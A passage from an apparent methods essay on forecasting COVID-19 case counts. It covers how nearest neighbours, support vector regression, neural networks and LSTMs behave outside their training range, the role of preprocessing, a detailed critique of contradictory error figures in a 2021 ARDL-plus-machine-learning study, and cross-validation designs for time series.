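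The choice of lags matters as much as the number of neighbours. With lag 1 alone, 500 cases during a rise and 500 during a fall are identical inputs, and averaging what followed them gives a forecast of roughly no change. A second lag separates the two, but every additional lag makes close matches rarer in a short series. The scale of the inputs also matters. If case counts are in the thousands and a search index runs from 0 to 100, the index has almost no effect on the distances until the researcher rescales the inputs. Support vector regression with a radial kernel has the same problem, but trees don't, because their splits depend only on the order of the values.

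### Neural networks

A feed-forward neural network with one hidden layer computes several weighted sums of the lags, bends each one with an activation function $g$, and adds up the results:

$$\hat{y}(x) = c + \sum_{j} v_j\, g\Big(a_j + \sum_i w_{ji}\, x_i\Big)$$

Each term in the outer sum is a hidden unit. Common activation functions are ReLU, which is $\max(0, z)$, and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which levels off at −1 and 1. Without an activation function, the network would reduce to a linear regression. Deeper networks pass the outputs of the hidden units through more layers of the same kind.

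Training starts from random weights and improves them in small steps. Suppose a network has one ReLU unit, no constants, an input weight of $w = 0.5$ and an output weight of $v = 1$, with cases counted in hundreds. For a lag of 1.0 and a true count of 1.1, its forecast is 0.5. Backpropagation works backwards from this error of −0.6 to find the slope of half the squared error with respect to each weight, which is −0.3 for $v$ and −0.6 for $w$. With a learning rate of 0.1, $v$ rises to 1.03 and $w$ to 0.56, and the next forecast is 0.577. Training repeats these steps many times over all the rows.

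If $w$ had started at −0.5, the hidden unit would have produced zero, both slopes would have been zero and this row would have changed nothing. The starting weights can therefore affect the finished model. *From Prediction to Prescription* (2020) trained a feed-forward network ten times on the same COVID-19 data. The network's average error on 14-day case forecasts was 1,089,126 cases, with a spread between runs of 540,789. A single training run could therefore have given a good or bad result by luck.

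Neural networks have the most settings of the four methods. The researcher has to choose the number of layers and units, the activation function, the learning rate, the number of training steps and usually a penalty on large weights.

Many COVID-19 studies use recurrent networks, which read the lags one day at a time and carry a memory forward. In the most common type, the long short-term memory (LSTM) network, the memory $m_t$ and the output $h_t$ of a unit follow

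$$m_t = f_t\, m_{t-1} + i_t\, \tilde{m}_t \qquad\qquad h_t = o_t \tanh(m_t)$$

where $\tilde{m}_t$ is new information from the current day. The forget gate $f_t$, the input gate $i_t$ and the output gate $o_t$ are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current input and its previous output. They determine how much old memory it keeps, how much new information it adds and how much it passes on. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a simpler version with two gates and no separate memory. Both can learn which days matter without a fixed coefficient for each lag, but they have many weights to estimate.

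### Forecasting beyond the training range

If reported cases have been growing by 10% a day and have just reached a record of 1,000, another week of the same growth will take them to 1,949. A random forest or nearest-neighbours forecast is an average of counts from the training data, so it cannot exceed 1,000 and will be at least 949 cases too low. The error will usually be larger, because the average includes lower counts. The three nearest neighbours of today's count were followed by counts of 1,000, 909 and 826, which give a forecast of 912, lower than the persistence forecast of 1,000. Chumachenko, Meniailov and colleagues (2022), in *Investigation of Statistical Machine Learning Models for COVID-19 Epidemic Process Simulation*, used both methods to forecast up to 30 days ahead, over which growth of 10% a day would multiply cases by 17.

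The ceiling also affects forecasts outside epidemiology. In *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019), random forests failed to beat linear regression at predicting US corn yields, partly because they could not forecast a record harvest. Newer methods can have a similar weakness. *From Tables to Time* (2025) adapts TabPFN-v2, a neural network pretrained on synthetic tables, to time series, and reports that its forecasts stay within or close to the range of the observed values.

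Support vector regression with a radial kernel can forecast fewer cases as the current count rises. Far from the training rows, all the similarities approach zero, so only the constant $b$ remains in Smola and Schölkopf's formula. In an example with two training rows and a single lag, 400 cases led to 440 and 900 led to 990. With a kernel width of 200 and an exact fit to both rows, the forecast is 966 after a day with 1,000 cases, 808 after 1,200 and 718 after 1,500. At higher counts it approaches 715, the value of $b$. A wider kernel delays the fall. With a width of 1,000, the forecast after a day with 1,949 cases is 1,360, which is above anything in the training data but well below the 2,144 that 10% growth would give.

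A neural network's predictions outside its training data depend on its activation function. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, proved that far from the training data a ReLU network approaches a straight line and a tanh network approaches a constant. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that ReLU networks become linear almost as soon as they leave the training range, where straight lines fitted to their predictions always had an R-squared above 0.99. Networks with other activation functions can be harder to predict. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) found that a network of GELU units diverged on both sides, although GELU itself, a smooth relative of ReLU, flattens on one side and rises on the other.

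A straight line would be ideal for growth of 10% a day, since tomorrow's count is always 1.1 times today's, but the network has to learn the right line. Xu and colleagues proved that ReLU networks recover a linear rule if the training inputs cover every direction from zero, and found much larger errors when some inputs were always of one sign. Raw case counts are never negative. Subtracting the average would produce both signs, but lags of the same series rise and fall together, so hardly any training rows combine a very high lag 1 with a very low lag 2. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect a network to learn the right line from case counts.

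LSTM networks have a maximum forecast, which can be lower than the largest value in their training data. The maximum exists because each unit's output lies between −1 and 1, and the final layer adds up these outputs with fixed weights. Baste, Klotz and colleagues calculated it for a model of river flow in Switzerland in *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks* (2025). It was 73 millimetres a day, although the training data contained a flood of 183. Even with 1,000 millimetres of rain a day, the forecasts never exceeded 60. A larger network trained on more rivers reached 110, while its training data went up to 299. *HydroTuring* (2026) found the same weakness in a published flood-forecasting LSTM, which turned only 35 of 526 millimetres of extra rain into runoff. The maximum comes from the network's construction, so an LSTM trained on raw case counts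 has one too.

### When preprocessing decides the result

Having the model predict how the count changes, instead of the count itself, avoids much of the problem. In the example of steady 10% growth up to 1,000 cases, this choice determines the highest forecast a random forest or nearest neighbours could make for a week later.

| What the model predicts | Highest possible forecast |
|---|---|
| Count | 1,000 |
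| Logarithm of the count | 1,000 |
| Daily change in the count | 1,636 |
| Daily change in the logarithm | 1,949 |

Taking logarithms alone does not let these two methods forecast above 1,000 cases, because the largest logarithm in the training data is still that of 1,000. Training on daily changes allows higher forecasts, since the model can add up to 91 cases a day. The daily change in the logarithm is the growth rate, which was 0.095 on every training day. Any average of training days therefore gives 0.095, and the forecast is exactly right if that growth continues. However, the model still cannot forecast faster growth than it was trained on. If a new variant doubled cases every three days, the count would reach 5,040 in a week, but the forecast would still be 1,949.

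The inputs need to be transformed in the same way as the target. If a forest predicts growth rates from raw counts, it groups a record count with the highest earlier counts. If those counts came from the peak of the previous wave, when growth was stopping, the forest will forecast another peak.

*Short-term local predictions of COVID-19 in the United Kingdom* trained machine-learning models to predict the logarithm of the ratio of future to current weekly cases. *Real-time forecasting of COVID-19 spread according to protective behavior and vaccination* used weekly changes in the logarithm as the target for ARIMA models, so the technique can be used with both kinds of model. In *Spatiotemporal prediction of COVID-19 cases*, models for American counties did better with the logarithm of the case rate than with raw numbers.

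Preprocessing matters much less for an ordinary linear regression. If lag 1 is among the inputs, predicting the daily change and adding yesterday's count gives exactly the same forecast as predicting the count. Replacing lag 2 with the difference between lag 1 and lag 2 doesn't change the forecast either. That replacement makes a large difference to a tree, because it can then separate rising from falling days with one split instead of many. Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues (2020), in *Macroeconomic Data Transformations Matter*, tested transformed inputs on ten monthly economic indicators over 38 years. The best forecasts used extra transformed inputs, such as moving averages of the lags, for eight of the ten indicators one month ahead and for nine three months ahead. The gains were greatest with random forests and boosted trees, another method that combines many trees.

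In the invented series, the ranking of methods can depend entirely on preprocessing. Suppose the researcher subtracts the average of each row's two lags from both lags and from the count to be predicted, then adds it back after forecasting. The first training row, with lags of 50 and 60 and a count of 80, becomes −5, 5 and 25. The forecast for day 7 from two nearest neighbours rises from 120 to 145. Linear regression on the same transformed rows also gives 145, and the two methods agree on day 8 as well. The table compares their mean absolute errors with the earlier ones on raw counts, for the original series and for the version in which the wave kept rising.

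| Model | Counts of 120 and 100 | Counts of 150 and 170 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, raw counts | 34.5 | 8.5 |
| Two nearest neighbours, raw counts | 10.0 | 40.0 |
| Either method, row average subtracted | 37.5 | 5.0 |

With the same preprocessing, the difference between the two methods disappears. They would not agree this closely on a real series, but a gap between a regression and a forest on raw counts may come mostly from preprocessing. The first column also shows that transformation does not always improve a forecast. The raw nearest-neighbours forecast did well there because its ceiling happened to keep it low just as cases started to fall.

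Hewamalage and colleagues reached a similar result with a series that followed a random walk. Without preprocessing, the machine-learning models could barely predict values outside the training range. After differencing, their forecasts were much like persistence forecasts.

### What flexibility gains and costs

The case for a flexible method is strongest when growth changes at a threshold. Suppose a government brings in restrictions whenever daily cases exceed 1,000, and cases grow by 10% a day below that level and shrink by 5% above it. A tree can capture this with one split. If half the days fell on each side, a linear model with a single growth rate would estimate 2.5%, which is wrong for every day. An econometrician who knew about the rule could add a variable for it, but a forest can find the threshold from the data. Flexible methods can also capture growth that slows gradually as a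 wave gets larger, and interactions between variables, for example if symptom searches predict cases well when tests are plentiful but badly when they run short.

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues divide a forecast error into approximation error, estimation error and noise. Approximation error arises when the method cannot represent the true relationship, and estimation error when there are too few data to estimate that relationship accurately. Making a method more flexible reduces approximation error but usually increases estimation error. A linear regression on seven lags has 8 coefficients, while a neural network with the same lags and ten hidden units has 91 weights and constants. A large network could in principle learn useful transformations of its inputs by itself, but Goulet Coulombe and colleagues call this a dead end when data are few and noisy and there are many inputs.

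Daily case counts are also less informative than the number of rows suggests. If neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.9 that fades steadily with distance, 300 days give about as precise an estimate of the average as 16 independent observations would. There is even less information about turning points, since a series of 300 days may contain only two or three peaks. A forest then has only two or three examples from which to learn when growth stops, however many rows surround each peak. *Curse of Small Sample Size in Forecasting of the Active Cases* (2020) attributes the poor results of complex models early in the pandemic to short series.

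### What a fair comparison with a linear model requires

For a fair comparison, both models need the same information. *Real-time Prediction of the Daily Incidence of COVID-19* gave random forests 21 days of past incidence and Google search data for 215 countries and territories. If such a forest beat a regression on two lags of cases, the extra inputs could be the reason. An ARDL model could also use the search data, and an information criterion or a penalty on large coefficients could limit the number of lags.

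A comparison is most informative when the study runs every method on every version of the data, such as raw counts and growth rates. If the ranking changes between versions, the results are better evidence about preprocessing than about the methods. If the random forest wins on both, its flexibility becomes a much more plausible explanation for its accuracy.

Tuning effort is harder to equalise because the methods have different settings. Trying three values for each of a support vector model's three settings means fitting 27 versions, and comparing the best of them with one untuned regression gives the support vector model 26 extra chances. The regression also has settings to choose, including its lags, the length of its training window and whether to use logarithms. One workable rule is to try the same number of versions of each method and pick the version with the smallest errors on a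 part of the training data set aside.

Support vector regression comes close to minimising mean absolute error. If the study ranks models by that measure, the linear regression should also minimise absolute rather than squared errors.

A method that depends on random numbers needs several runs with different seeds, which are the numbers that determine the random choices. Reporting only the best run seriously understates the error. If a network's error averages 100 cases and varies between runs with a standard deviation of 20, the best of ten runs will have an error of about 69 on average, provided the errors are normally distributed. The researcher can report the average error and its spread, or average the forecasts themselves, as Baste and colleagues did with five LSTM networks. Averaged forecasts are often more accurate than a typical single network's, so the study should state whether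 it tested averaged forecasts or single networks. A least-squares regression needs only one run because it gives the same forecast every time.

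## The 2021 study that combined distributed lags with machine learning

In *Comparative analysis of machine learning approaches to analyze and predict the COVID-19* (2021), Naeem, Yu and colleagues fitted ARDL regressions to choose lags, then used those lags in all four machine-learning methods: a random forest, support vector regression, nearest neighbours and a neural network. They concluded that the neural network forecast best. But they never scored the ARDL models on the test data, so the study cannot show that any of the machine-learning methods beats ARDL. The network's reported errors are also so small that they contradict other figures in the same tables.

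### Data, lags and settings

The data come from the *COVID-19 Data Repository by the Center for Systems Science and Engineering*, a public collection that Johns Hopkins University updated until March 2023. Naeem and colleagues took the worldwide cumulative totals of confirmed cases, recoveries and deaths from 22 January 2020 to 18 August 2021 and converted them to daily figures. They used the first 459 of the 574 values in each series, up to 24 April 2021, for training and the last 115 for testing.

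For each series, they fitted an ARDL regression with a few lags, guided by adjusted R-squared and a preference for short equations, and removed the insignificant terms. This left three equations.

| Series to predict | Its own lags | Other inputs | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1 and 2 | Confirmed cases 1, 2 and 3 days earlier; recoveries on the same day and 2 days earlier | 0.903 |
| Confirmed cases | 1, 2 and 3 | Recoveries 1 day earlier | 0.829 |
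| Recoveries | 1, 2 and 3 | Confirmed cases on the same day | 0.868 |

The equations use lags of at most three days. They and the machine-learning models that reuse their inputs therefore lack a seven-day lag, the simplest way to reproduce the weekly reporting cycle.

The random forest had 500 trees, each grown on 70% of the rows. Support vector regression had a radial kernel, a cost parameter of 100 and a tolerance of 0.3. The number of neighbours was the square root of the number of rows, or about 21 for 459 training days. The network had four hidden layers and eight hidden units for deaths, and two layers and four units for recoveries. The study does not include the network's layout for confirmed cases.

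Naeem and colleagues did not tune all the methods with equal care. They chose the network's layout by trial and error to minimise MAPE, but they took the number of neighbours from a rule of thumb and left most of the forest's settings at their defaults. The tolerance for support vector regression may have been too wide. Their software, the R package e1071, standardises the counts by default, so with a tolerance of 0.3, errors of up to 0.3 standard deviations are not penalised. If daily deaths had a standard deviation of 4,000, the model could miss by 1,200 deaths a day without penalty.

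These are the RMSEs on the test data:

| Method | Deaths | Confirmed cases | Recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 885.55 | 5,089.01 | 6,497.09 |
| Support vector regression | 1,495.68 | 10,094.99 | 15,120.26 |
| Nearest neighbours | 1,852.19 | 6,609.65 | 12,650.43 |
| Neural network | 0.704 | 65.08 | 1,057.52 |

Naeem and colleagues called the network "preferable as a robust forecast model" and recommended it to policymakers for short-term planning. They acknowledged that they had left out lockdowns, social distancing and vaccination, and that such models might not work in countries with different circumstances.

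### The missing score for the ARDL models

The only measures of accuracy for the ARDL models describe how well they fit the data used to estimate them. The main one is the residual standard error, which is roughly the RMSE on that data. It is 57,720 for the deaths equation. This can't be meaningfully compared with the network's 0.704, because the two figures come from different days and, as shown below, probably from different series.

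The same careless comparison can also favour the regression. In Naeem and colleagues' February 2021 preprint, the ARDL equation for deaths had a residual standard error of 998.7, while the test RMSEs of the random forest, support vector regression and nearest neighbours ranged from 3,883 to 5,256. On those figures, the ARDL model would beat three of the four machine-learning methods. This comparison is no more valid, because the residual standard error was calculated on the training data, which a model usually fits better than new data.

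Scoring the equations on the test days would have taken very little work, since the coefficients were already available. It would also have been worthwhile, because the introduction cites a study by Mojjada and colleagues that compared four methods on ten-day forecasts and found the linear model most effective.

### Which information the models used

Two of the three equations include same-day values of another series. The deaths equation, for example, includes the same day's recoveries, so a test-day forecast using its inputs can only be made ex-post, once that day's recoveries are known. This doesn't obviously favour any of the four machine-learning methods, since they all used these inputs, but it makes their errors a poor guide to how accurate real forecasts would be.

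Recoveries are also the least reliable of the three series. CSSE describes its recovery counts as estimates, based on local media and official reports, which may be "substantially lower than the true number". The American figures were particularly bad. *Monitoring the pandemic* (2021) took the total cases confirmed up to 45 days earlier and subtracted all recoveries and deaths to date. If most people recovered within 45 days, the result should have been negative, but it was mostly positive.

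In *Recovery data to be discountinued*, Johns Hopkins (JHU CSSE) announced that it would withdraw recovery data from 4 August and leave later dates empty. About 14 of the 115 test days therefore have no recovery counts. All three equations involve recoveries, so on those days the models lacked either an input or the value to predict. Naeem and colleagues do not mention this gap. They also forecast all three series for the 15 days after 18 August without explaining what they used for recovery counts, which had been missing for two weeks by then.

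The missing days help to answer another question, which is whether the researchers chose the lags from the training data alone. The F-statistic of a regression depends on R-squared, on the number of inputs $k$ and on $d$, the number of rows minus the number of coefficients:

$$F = \frac{R^2/k}{(1-R^2)/d} \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = F\,k\,\frac{1-R^2}{R^2}$$

For the confirmed-cases equation, $F$ is 670.8, $k$ is 4 and R-squared is 0.8294, which gives $d = 552$. Adding the five coefficients and the three days lost to lags makes 560 days. The training data had only 459 days, but the whole series without its last 14 days has exactly 560. The recoveries equation also gives 560, as does the deaths equation if it had eight inputs, although the study lists seven.

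Naeem and colleagues therefore seem to have fitted the ARDL models to every day with recovery counts, including about 100 test days. If so, the test data influenced the choice of lags. The effect on the errors is probably small, since there were only a few candidate lags, and it applies to all four methods. It would matter more in a comparison with the ARDL models themselves, which would have been scored on days they had been fitted to.

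The study's account of cross-validation raises a similar doubt. For support vector regression, the researchers describe a grid search with tenfold cross-validation on both the training and testing parts of the data, with the results averaged. Elsewhere they write that they used tenfold cross-validation for each model. They may have refitted the models to some of the test days to predict others, in which case the test errors would not be forecast errors.

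According to PeerJ's *Review History* (2021), a reviewer asked in April 2021 how tenfold cross-validation "reflects the timeline". The reviewer also pointed out that predicting 8 November is not very hard, even for a simple model, when the data for 7 November are available, and suggested forecasting a week or more ahead. The published version still describes the cross-validation the same way and does not report errors by forecast horizon. Neither the reviewers nor the editor asked for a test of the ARDL models.

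The study also has no persistence forecast, so its tables don't show whether any method beat repeating the previous day's count. It states that "the testing set is then used to select the best model". With four methods and one far ahead, this would hardly change the ranking. But the winner's error is still a slightly optimistic estimate of its error on new data, and a much more optimistic one if the researchers also used the test days to search for the network's layout.

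### Errors that contradict each other

The network's mean absolute error for deaths on the test days was 0.664, which means its predictions of deaths reported worldwide were off by less than one death on average for almost four months. TrendMacro (2021), using the Johns Hopkins data, gives 9,693 deaths for 12 June alone. CSSE warns that irregular reporting by some countries causes spikes in the data, and recommends smoothing before modelling. A model with three days of lags could not plausibly predict such irregular reporting that accurately.

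The study's own R-squared values also rule it out. Together with the RMSEs, they imply a standard deviation for the test counts:

$$\text{standard deviation} = \frac{\text{RMSE}}{\sqrt{1-R^2}}$$

For deaths, the forest's RMSE of 885.55 and R-squared of 0.895 imply that the observed values have a standard deviation of 2,733, while the network's RMSE of 0.704 and R-squared of 0.881 imply a standard deviation of 2. Both models were predicting the same 115 numbers, so each column of the following table should have the same value in every row.

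| Implied by the results for | Deaths | Confirmed cases | Recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 2,733 | 10,950 | 13,637 |
| Support vector regression | 2,985 | 19,913 | 28,273 |
| Nearest neighbours | 3,399 | 12,491 | 26,208 |
| Neural network | 2 | 143 | 2,472 |

The smaller disagreements may not be errors, because some software reports the squared correlation between forecasts and counts as R-squared, and this can be higher than the value from the usual formula. It cannot be lower, so it does not explain the network's results. With a standard deviation of 2,733 and an RMSE of 0.704, either version of R-squared would be above 0.9999999.

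If the network's R-squared for deaths is right and its RMSE is wrong, the RMSE should be about 943, and the forest would have forecast deaths more accurately. Naeem and colleagues write that the network had the highest R-squared for deaths, but their table gives 0.881 for the network and 0.895 for the forest. The network's R-squared is higher for confirmed cases (0.794 to 0.784) and recoveries (0.817 to 0.773). The two models are fairly close on R-squared but far apart on RMSE.

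Some of the other results are impossible on their own. The average error cannot exceed the RMSE, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the average error but not in the RMSE. Yet for recoveries on the test days, the forest has an average error of 25,810 and an RMSE of 6,497. On the training data for deaths, the network has an average error of 0.166 and an RMSE of 0.027.

The percentage errors for confirmed cases are also hard to reconcile with the case counts. Dividing a model's mean absolute error by its MAPE gives a weighted average of the daily counts, which has to lie between the lowest and the highest count. For the forest, 3,733 divided by 7.83% is about 47,700. At least one test day would therefore need a count that low, but TrendMacro gives 371,902 for 12 June, near the middle of the test period. The network's figures imply an average of about 286,000, which is at least the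 right order of magnitude.

The ARDL results also have a problem, because their residual standard error of 57,720 is impossible for daily deaths. Daily deaths never exceeded 20,752, according to the study, so guessing 10,000 every day would never be off by more than 10,752. A least-squares regression with a constant fits the data it was estimated on at least as well as any such fixed guess.

The equations may be mislabeled. Dividing an equation's residual standard error by √(1 − adjusted R²) gives the standard deviation of the series it was fitted to.

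| Label in the study | Residual standard error | Adjusted R² | Implied standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 57,720 | 0.9014 | 183,800 |
| Confirmed cases | 1,727 | 0.8281 | 4,165 |
| Recoveries | 67,030 | 0.867 | 183,800 |

The "deaths" and "recoveries" equations appear to describe the same series, and that series is far too variable to be deaths. The "confirmed cases" equation would suit daily deaths well. The series are also mixed up elsewhere in the paper. The data section gives daily deaths as 671,127, and the symbols for confirmed cases and recoveries are swapped between the general and fitted equations.

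The abstract doesn't match the tables either. It gives the best models' MAPE as 0.003 for confirmed cases, 0.006 for recoveries and 0.115 for deaths, while the tables give 0.014, 0.108 and 0.003. The abstract's figure for confirmed cases is the tables' figure for deaths, and its other two figures do not appear in the test tables.

It is unclear from the text how these errors arose. Mislabelled series would explain the ARDL results, but not the network's tiny errors. Those could have come from fitting the network to the test days or from including the value to be predicted among its inputs. The general equation for confirmed cases has the same day's confirmed cases on both sides, though this may be a misprint. Neither explanation would account for the low R-squared.

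According to the review history, the editor asked for R-squared in April and July, and again on 20 September 2021 for all six accuracy tables. Naeem and colleagues resubmitted the article two days later, and the editor accepted it the next day. They may have calculated the new R-squared columns from a different run of the models, but PeerJ's record doesn't confirm this. The article's supplements include the code and three data files, so the obvious way to check would be to rerun the code. The journal's page for the article had no correction notice in September 2025.

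### The preprint and its different ranking

The preprint used the same four methods on a shorter series. It reports 366 daily values up to 18 January 2021, with a test period that began on 8 November 2020. The stated 252 training days and 74 test days add up to only 326, so 252 may be a misprint for 292. Both versions list the same settings for the forest, support vector regression and the network.

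The network performed best there as well. But for deaths, nearest neighbours ranked first among the other three methods in the preprint and last in the published article.

| Method | Deaths RMSE, preprint | Deaths RMSE, published article |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 4,313 | 886 |
| Support vector regression | 5,256 | 1,496 |
| Nearest neighbours | 3,883 | 1,852 |
| Neural network | 36 | 0.7 |

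The results were more stable for the other two series, confirmed cases and recoveries. In both versions, the forest had the lowest RMSE of these three methods for each series, and support vector regression had the highest.

Several things changed between the versions, so the new order for deaths has no single explanation. The test period moved from winter to the following spring and summer, the training data covered a longer period, and the lags changed. In the preprint, the deaths equation used one lag of deaths, same-day recoveries, and confirmed cases from the same day and the two days before. The published equation has two lags of deaths and no same-day confirmed cases. The editor may have contributed to the change in lags by asking the researchers to report significance at a threshold of 0.005, which two of the preprint's terms would have failed.

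The forecast errors in the preprint suggest why three of the methods did so badly on deaths that winter. The forest's forecasts were too low by 3,474 deaths on average, and its mean absolute error was 3,510, so nearly all of its error was in the same direction. Support vector regression and nearest neighbours also forecast too low. Dividing the forest's mean absolute error by its MAPE gives about 12,400 deaths a day in the test period, while the median for the whole series was 5,466. The ceiling on forecasts from forests and nearest neighbours would explain why both methods forecast too low during a record winter. In the published version, the forest's forecasts were too high by only 11 deaths on average. If this explanation is right, much of the improvement came from an easier test period.

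The reviewer had also asked for a test on an external, non-overlapping data set. The published article instead tests the models on a later part of the same world series. This still provides some new evidence, because none of the test days from April to August 2021 were in the preprint. The preprint and the article used different test periods and different lags, and three of the four methods rank in a different order for deaths.

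### Choosing lags with a regression

The study has some merits. The data are public, the researchers list most of their settings and publish their code, and all four machine-learning methods start from the same inputs, which many comparisons do not ensure. The researchers also print their equations in full, and without them most of the contradictions would have been impossible to find.

Using an ARDL model to choose lags for other methods is also reasonable. Neural networks and nearest-neighbour methods both perform poorly with too many inputs when the series is short. A regression quickly narrows the list of lags using a rule that other researchers can repeat.

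The drawback is that a linear regression finds lags with linear effects. If a lag's effect depends on another variable, its average effect might be too weak to pass a significance test, and the regression would discard a lag that a forest could have used. This selection can therefore remove part of the forest's advantage before the models are compared.

A researcher could easily test whether selecting lags with the ARDL model improves forecasts. They could run each method twice, once with the lags that the ARDL model selects from the training data and once with the last seven days of every series, and score the ARDL model on the same test days. Naeem and colleagues ran only the first version, so their results do not show whether the selected lags helped.

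## Splitting a time series into training and test data

Naeem and colleagues used both a test on the last 115 days and tenfold cross-validation, which come from different traditions. Bergmeir and Benítez, in *On the use of cross-validation for time series predictor evaluation*, note that forecasters traditionally reserve the end of a series for testing. Machine-learning researchers usually use cross-validation, which tests on every row in turn and so makes better use of scarce data. The choice determines whether a model learns from days after the forecast origin and whether the test data influence the model, so it affects the second and third premises.

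### Four designs on one short series

A hold-out split fits the model to the first part of the series and tests it once on the rest. Rolling-origin evaluation makes forecasts from several origins, using only the rows before each one. As the origin moves forward, the training data either grow (an expanding window) or drop the oldest row for each new row added (a sliding window).

K-fold cross-validation shuffles the rows, splits them into K groups called folds, and tests the model on each fold after fitting it on the others. Blocked cross-validation does the same without shuffling, so each fold is a run of consecutive days.

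The invented series of eight counts (50, 60, 80, 100, 110, 130, 120, 100) gives six rows, one for each day from 3 to 8. The table lists the rows each design uses and the mean absolute error of a forecast from two nearest neighbours. Semicolons separate rounds of testing. The shuffled folds are one possible draw.

| Design | Test days | Training days | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold-out | 7 and 8 | 3–6 | 10.0 |
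| Rolling origin, expanding window | 6; 7; 8 | 3–5; 3–6; 3–7 | 16.7 |
| Rolling origin, sliding window | 6; 7; 8 | 3–5; 4–6; 5–7 | 16.7 |
| Threefold, shuffled | 3, 6; 4, 7; 5, 8 | 4, 5, 7, 8; 3, 5, 6, 8; 3, 4, 6, 7 | 13.3 |
| Threefold, blocked | 3, 4; 5, 6; 7, 8 | 5–8; 3, 4, 7, 8; 3–6 | 16.7 |

Cross-validation gives a lower error with shuffled folds than with a rolling origin, even though both test the same method on the same six days. To predict day 6, the shuffled version averages the counts for days 5 and 7 and is off by 15. A forecaster on day 5 could not have known the count for day 7. The rolling-origin model trains only on days 3 to 5 and is off by 25.

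Blocked cross-validation also trains on days after the test block, and the rows at the edges of the block still share lags with neighbouring rows outside it. Some versions therefore delete the training rows closest to the test block to leave a gap. With two lags, the gap should be at least two rows on each side. A two-row gap would leave no training rows in the invented series when days 5 and 6 are the test block, but in a series of 300 days it would remove at most four rows per fold.

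Rolling origins produce many more forecasts than a single origin. If the first 100 days of a 300-day series are used only for training, seven-day-ahead forecasts can be made from 194 origins. A single fixed origin gives only one, and Hewamalage and colleagues warn that its error may reflect a pattern peculiar to that part of the series. They consider an expanding window suitable for short series, while a sliding window can help autoregressive machine-learning models, which represent time only through their lags. Once a sliding window has moved past an old wave with different dynamics, that wave no longer influences the forecasts.

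A comparison can also be unfair if one model is refitted more often than the other. Hewamalage and colleagues observe that researchers usually refit ARIMA models at every forecast origin, but often give a machine-learning model new inputs without retraining it. If a study refits its regression every day but trains its neural network once, only the regression can adapt to a new variant.

### Why one test set cannot do two jobs

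Researchers use held-back data to tune a model and to estimate how large its errors will be on new data. If they use the same days for both, the estimate is too low, because the setting that performs best on those days does so partly by chance.

In the invented series, a researcher could avoid tuning on the test data by fitting on days 3 to 5, tuning on day 6 and testing on days 7 and 8. With one neighbour, the forecast misses day 6 by 20, compared with 25 for two neighbours and 33 for three, so the researcher picks one. After refitting on days 3 to 6, the one-neighbour model has a test error of 20, compared with 15 for persistence. A researcher who tuned on the test days would pick two neighbours and report a test error of 10.

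Forecasters usually split the series into three consecutive parts: one for training, one for validation, which is used for tuning, and one for testing. In a rolling-origin evaluation, the model has to be retuned within each training window. Otherwise, the settings for an early forecast would depend on data from later days.

*Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* (2021) separates choosing the best model from estimating its error. A split that made every model's error look 10% too low would bias the estimates but leave the ranking unchanged. A flawed split is a bigger problem when it helps some models more than others, because the ranking can then change.

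### The dispute over shuffled cross-validation

The usual objection to shuffling is that neighbouring days have nearly identical data. In shuffled tenfold cross-validation on 300 rows, about 99% of test days have at least one adjacent day in the training data. A test day's case count also appears as a lagged value in the training rows for later days.

*A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series* (Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo, 2018) shows that K-fold cross-validation can be valid for purely autoregressive models with uncorrelated errors. The error here is the part of each count that the lags cannot explain. Two rows with similar lags should have similar forecasts, so similar inputs are harmless, but correlated errors between rows can make the validation unreliable.

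The algebra makes this clearer. Let $y_i = \mu_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $\mu_i$ is the best possible forecast from the lags and $\varepsilon_i$ is the unpredictable remainder. If $m_i$ is the forecast of a model fitted without row $i$, its squared error is

$$(y_i - m_i)^2 = \varepsilon_i^2 + (\mu_i - m_i)^2 + 2\varepsilon_i(\mu_i - m_i)$$

The first term is the same for every model. The middle term measures how far the model is from the best forecast, which is what the researcher wants to compare. The last term has to average zero for the comparison to work. If the remainders $\varepsilon_i$ on neighbouring days are correlated, a flexible model can learn part of the test row's remainder from the training rows. Then $m_i$ is positively correlated with $\varepsilon_i$, the last term is negative on average, and the measured error is too small.

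Bergmeir and colleagues also simulated three kinds of stationary series, including one with three relevant lags and one with a yearly cycle. Each kind had 1,000 series of 200 values. Cross-validation estimated the models' true errors more accurately than a hold-out split, provided the models were correctly specified. This is plausible, since a hold-out split of 200 values leaves few for testing, which makes the error estimate noisy.

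Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, argues that uncorrelated errors are not enough to make cross-validation unbiased. Suppose each count depends only on the one before it. The remainder $\varepsilon_i$ is part of the count on day $i$, which is an input for day $i+1$ and affects every later day. A coefficient estimated from those later days therefore depends on $\varepsilon_i$, and the last term of the equation generally does not average to zero. The final day of the series is the exception because no days follow it. The bias shrinks toward zero as the series gets longer, but it can differ between models and so change their ranking.

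Lusompa proves that shuffled cross-validation is biased but does not measure the bias. In Bergmeir and colleagues' simulations, the bias was evidently smaller than the noise in a single hold-out estimate. The two results are compatible because shuffled cross-validation can be slightly biased and still be a better choice than a single hold-out set for a short, stationary series with a well-specified model.

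### Do the conditions hold for epidemic counts?

An ARDL model with a search index is not purely autoregressive, because the index is an outside input. According to Lusompa, such inputs would be harmless if they were strictly exogenous, meaning that the errors in $y$ were unrelated to past, present or future values of $x$. Symptom searches probably fail this condition, because they respond to news of high case counts. *Cross-validatory model selection for Bayesian autoregressions with exogenous regressors* (2023) cautions that large-sample results overlook sampling variability in small samples, and one country's epidemic is a small sample.

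The errors may well be correlated too. If a model has no seven-day lag, for example, its errors on successive Sundays are likely to be similar. *lassopack* (2019), a guide to regression software, suggests that K-fold can be used on a model with too many lags as long as the model is not badly wrong in other ways. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend checking the errors with the Ljung-Box test for correlation at different lags. Caceres and Hyndman include this test in their cross-validation software (*CVar {forecast}*).

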